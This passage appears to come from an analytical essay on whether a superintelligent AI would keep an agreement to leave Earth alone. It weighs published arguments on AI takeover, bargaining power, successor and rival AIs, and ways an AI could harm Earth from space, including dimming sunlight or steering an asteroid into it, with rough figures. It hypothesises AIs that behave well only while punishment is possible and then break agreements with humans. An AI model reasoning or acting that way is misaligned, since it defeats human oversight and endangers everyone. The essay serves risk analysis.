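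*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI whose output from the same resources keeps rising. Humans can bargain for a good share as long as the AI depends on their work, however capable it is. Once it is fully independent and doesn't care about them, they stay as well off as before AI only if they can do enough damage. Measured as a share of what the AI could produce with all the resources, that damage has to be larger than the share of resources that humans need.

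For example, if new technology let humans get ten times as much from the same resources, they could live as well as before on a tenth of them. Suppose humans could destroy 20% of the AI's potential output. If that output doubled every year and the amount they could destroy stayed the same, the share would fall to 10% after one year and 5% after two. Humans would therefore lose their protection within about a year.

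Mohseni's model divides a fixed stock of resources that humans once had to themselves. The model fits a struggle over Earth better than an arrangement in which a superintelligence has the rest of the solar system and would give up little by leaving Earth alone. Mohseni also cites an opposing argument by Barnett (2024) that an AI has less reason to harm humans once it no longer needs them.

### How much is Earth worth?

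In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) asks whether superintelligences that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would leave a hole for Earth. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, yet Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences likewise would not give up even this small share of sunlight without a reason to.

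The hole might have to be larger than this fraction suggests. Light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc, so it passes through an area much wider than Earth on its way here. A single shell of collectors at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun would need a hole covering about 3 parts in 100,000 of its surface to leave Earth's light untouched. That is about 65,000 times the earlier fraction, although collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the hole but missed Earth.

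The comparison with Arnault is also slightly unfair to humans, because they would be asking to keep what they already have. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 wouldn't steal $77 from him either. But not stealing is a human value, and a superintelligence may not share it.

Yudkowsky expects trade to fail as well. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Alone, the efficient country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. However, the example assumes that both countries continue to exist. Trade did not save working horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth the cost of its hay. For trade to protect them, humans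 would likewise have to turn their sunlight into something a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light.

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds two other possible gains. One is the energy stored in living things. Soares estimates, from rough memory, that burning what lives on a square metre yields as much energy as ten days of sunlight there, which would hardly matter to a machine that had most of the Sun's output. The other is safety, since humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks removing them would be easier than watching them for ever. This is a stronger reason than sunlight, because a rival superintelligence could threaten everything the first one had.

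### Reasons to spare it

The best-known reply is a comment on Soares's essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, on fictional characters and on gods they doubt exist. If an AI cared about humans even that much, *V* would be larger than *G*. Christiano thinks that minds as messy as those we know usually care a little about many things.

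Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as making it share human values. The AI might also end up caring about something that only resembles humans. People who want to protect nature may still want to change it to suit their tastes, and an AI might similarly replace people with a version it considers better, which Soares would not count as survival.

Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence. Christiano's argument seems stronger on one point, since even a very small preference for sparing humans would be enough for an AI to leave Earth alone. But an equally small preference could also lead it to take Earth, since it might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, for example, or slightly dislike humans.

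Trade might also work better than Yudkowsky allows, because a superintelligence would give up so little by leaving Earth alone. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman points to the value of humans for trade and science. Studying humans and their history might be worth a billionth of a superintelligence's income. That value could disappear once the superintelligence had studied them thoroughly or copied what it needed.

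A stranger reason the arrangement might last is that the superintelligence could be unsure who was watching. Christiano suggests that people who kept control of their own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A superintelligence that couldn't rule this out would have something to gain from restraint. Suppose it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that someone was testing it and would take away a thousandth of its wealth if it harmed humans. The expected loss from harming them would be a billionth of its wealth, about twice the value of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

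Soares grants that an AI might keep a record of human minds to sell to aliens, but finds some of the related arguments from decision theory confused. Another weakness of these arguments is that unknown observers could want almost anything. If the superintelligence thought the observers were as likely to reward it for using Earth efficiently as for leaving it alone, the two possibilities would cancel out.

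A more ordinary reason to keep the agreement is reputation among other AIs. An AI that seized Earth as soon as humans were weak would show every potential partner that it broke agreements with the weak. It could lose far more than 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income as a result, but only if other AIs were strong enough to matter. Soares doubts they would be, and expects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Other AIs might also consider its treatment of humans irrelevant to how it would treat them, much as a company's treatment of chickens is little evidence of whether it will pay its suppliers.

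Christiano agrees that the danger is serious and puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50%. But he thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a conflict between AIs. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month, which is almost nothing over millions of years. But in a race between two AIs that each double in size every year, a month's head start makes one 6% larger than the other, which could decide a war. Earth would then be worth millions of times more than its share of the sunlight.

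### What if it did harm without coming here?

A superintelligence could ruin Earth while keeping its promise to stay away. A swarm of solar collectors well inside Earth's orbit that caught a tenth of the Sun's light in every direction would block a tenth of Earth's sunlight. Soares expects Earth to freeze if an AI encloses the Sun completely. Whether it froze would depend on where the collectors sent their waste heat. Some of that heat might reach Earth as infrared light, but crops can't grow on infrared light.

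An agreement could limit how much the machines dim sunlight at Earth, instead of where they can be. Sunlight there varies by about 0.1% over the Sun's 11-year cycle, and satellites can measure even smaller changes. A rule that it must not fall more than 0.2% below its usual range would be easy to check, even with simple instruments, and nobody would need to know what the solar collectors were for.

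Asteroids are another way to harm Earth from space. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push a dangerous asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) includes this danger in a wider case against settling space.

A small force could be enough to steer an asteroid into Earth. Suppose an asteroid 300 m across would otherwise miss by a million kilometres. If we ignore the complications of its orbit, a steady force of about 570 newtons, roughly the weight of a person, would close that gap in ten years. An ion engine could supply that force with about 9 MW, a tenth of the heat such an asteroid gives off near Earth. At 20 km/s, the asteroid would hit with the energy of about 1,350 megatons of TNT, 27 times that of the largest nuclear test.

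If astronomers were already tracking the asteroid, they would have a fair chance of noticing that it had been diverted. Its acceleration would be only a thousandth of the level that stands out among natural objects, but after a year it would be about 10,000 km from its predicted position, which could give them years of warning. People on Earth could send spacecraft to push it back, although a much stronger opponent could destroy the spacecraft or choose an asteroid that nobody had catalogued. The opponent might also claim that it was only moving the asteroid to a mine, and that could remain true for most of the ten years.

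A separation agreement would therefore have to forbid certain effects on Earth as well as entry. It could require notice before anyone moved an asteroid onto a path that came within, say, ten million kilometres of Earth. Such rules would make violations easier to recognise, but once *C* was near zero they would restrain a superintelligence no better than the boundary would.

### Would the promise bind successors and rivals?

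A superintelligence that kept its word might still build others that did not. Yudkowsky argues that even a "lazy" AI, content with a little sunlight, could find it easiest to build a successor that worked harder and wanted more. Humans may also build more ambitious successors. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would treat it as a failure and build another. One unambitious AI is therefore poor evidence of how later ones will behave.

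The number of successors matters too. If each of 1,000 independent minds had a 99.9% chance of keeping the promise for a century, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them kept it. One defector might be enough to end the arrangement if the others did nothing.

Mohseni also considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Aligned AIs then keep their share of the population only if something reliably punishes the misaligned ones, such as monitors who catch them or customers who leave. If selfish AIs start as one in a million and outgrow the others by 10% each year, they would make up half the population after about 145 years.

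Seizing Earth would give a selfish AI little advantage, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But competition would favour AIs that take whatever they can reach, and such AIs would have no reason to spare Earth. An AI that spared only Earth could compete almost as well as one that spared nothing. A rule of sparing Earth might therefore survive competition for a very long time if the AIs had it from the start and copied it accurately.

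The first superintelligence's promise would not bind a second one that came from a secret laboratory on Earth, or from another country's colony, and never accepted the agreement. The first might also need to enter Earth to stop it. Forbidding entry would leave both humans and the first superintelligence exposed to the rival, but allowing it would create an exception that the first could later misuse. Israel gave a similar reason for entering the Golan strip in 2024.

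### What might keep it in place?

Humans would have the most bargaining power before the gap opened. They could use it to ask for slower growth, since Powell's condition depends on how fast strength shifts between rounds of bargaining. If capacity in space doubled every five years instead of every year, the largest yearly shift would fall from 17 percentage points to about 3.5. An early attack would then make sense only if the war would destroy less than about 3% of what was at stake. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit its own strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take some too, for the same reason.

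Slower growth would make an early war less likely, but the superintelligence would still be a thousand times as strong as Earth after a century. A permanent ceiling on its energy use would prevent this. But the superintelligence would have to accept the ceiling while it was still weak enough to need an agreement, and it could later exceed the ceiling in small steps. Humans would be less able to respond after each one.

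Humans could also try to keep the superintelligence dependent on something they supplied, such as advanced chips. In Mohseni's model, this dependence protects humans for as long as it lasts, however capable the superintelligence becomes. But a superintelligence with mines and energy would have strong reason to learn to make its own chips, and factories in space would be a warning that the protection was ending.

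Other AIs might enforce the boundary once humans no longer could. Shulman estimates that several superintelligent AI police for each human would cost little compared with keeping that human alive. The police could also address Soares's worry about a new rival by preventing humans from building one. But to watch humans closely, they would probably have to work on Earth, so inspectors could no longer treat every superintelligence they found there as a violation.

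Enforcers would need their own reason to act. AIs that had divided space among themselves might defend Earth's boundary because they feared their own boundaries would be violated next. States have sometimes reasoned this way, but in several of the failed separations no outside power thought it had enough at stake. The enforcers might also divide Earth among themselves or fight each other over it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that advanced AIs could solve humans' cooperation problems and still face harder ones of their own, as parents can stop their children from fighting and still fight each other.

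The last possibility is that the superintelligence wants to stay within its boundary. Yudkowsky points out that if it cared about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies need 800 GW, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A wish to leave Earth and its sunlight as they are would be narrower than a full set of human values and might be easier to describe. But nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligence that wish or ensure that every successor inherits it.

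While humans could still punish a violation, good behaviour would be weak evidence of this wish, because a superintelligence that cared only about the punishment would also stay away. Its behaviour once humans could no longer punish it would be better evidence. Suppose humans thought there was a 50% chance that it cared about the line, and that if it didn't, it would have a 20% chance of taking Earth each year once nothing deterred it. After ten years in which it left Earth alone, they could put the chance that it cared at about 90%, but by then they could do little if they were wrong.
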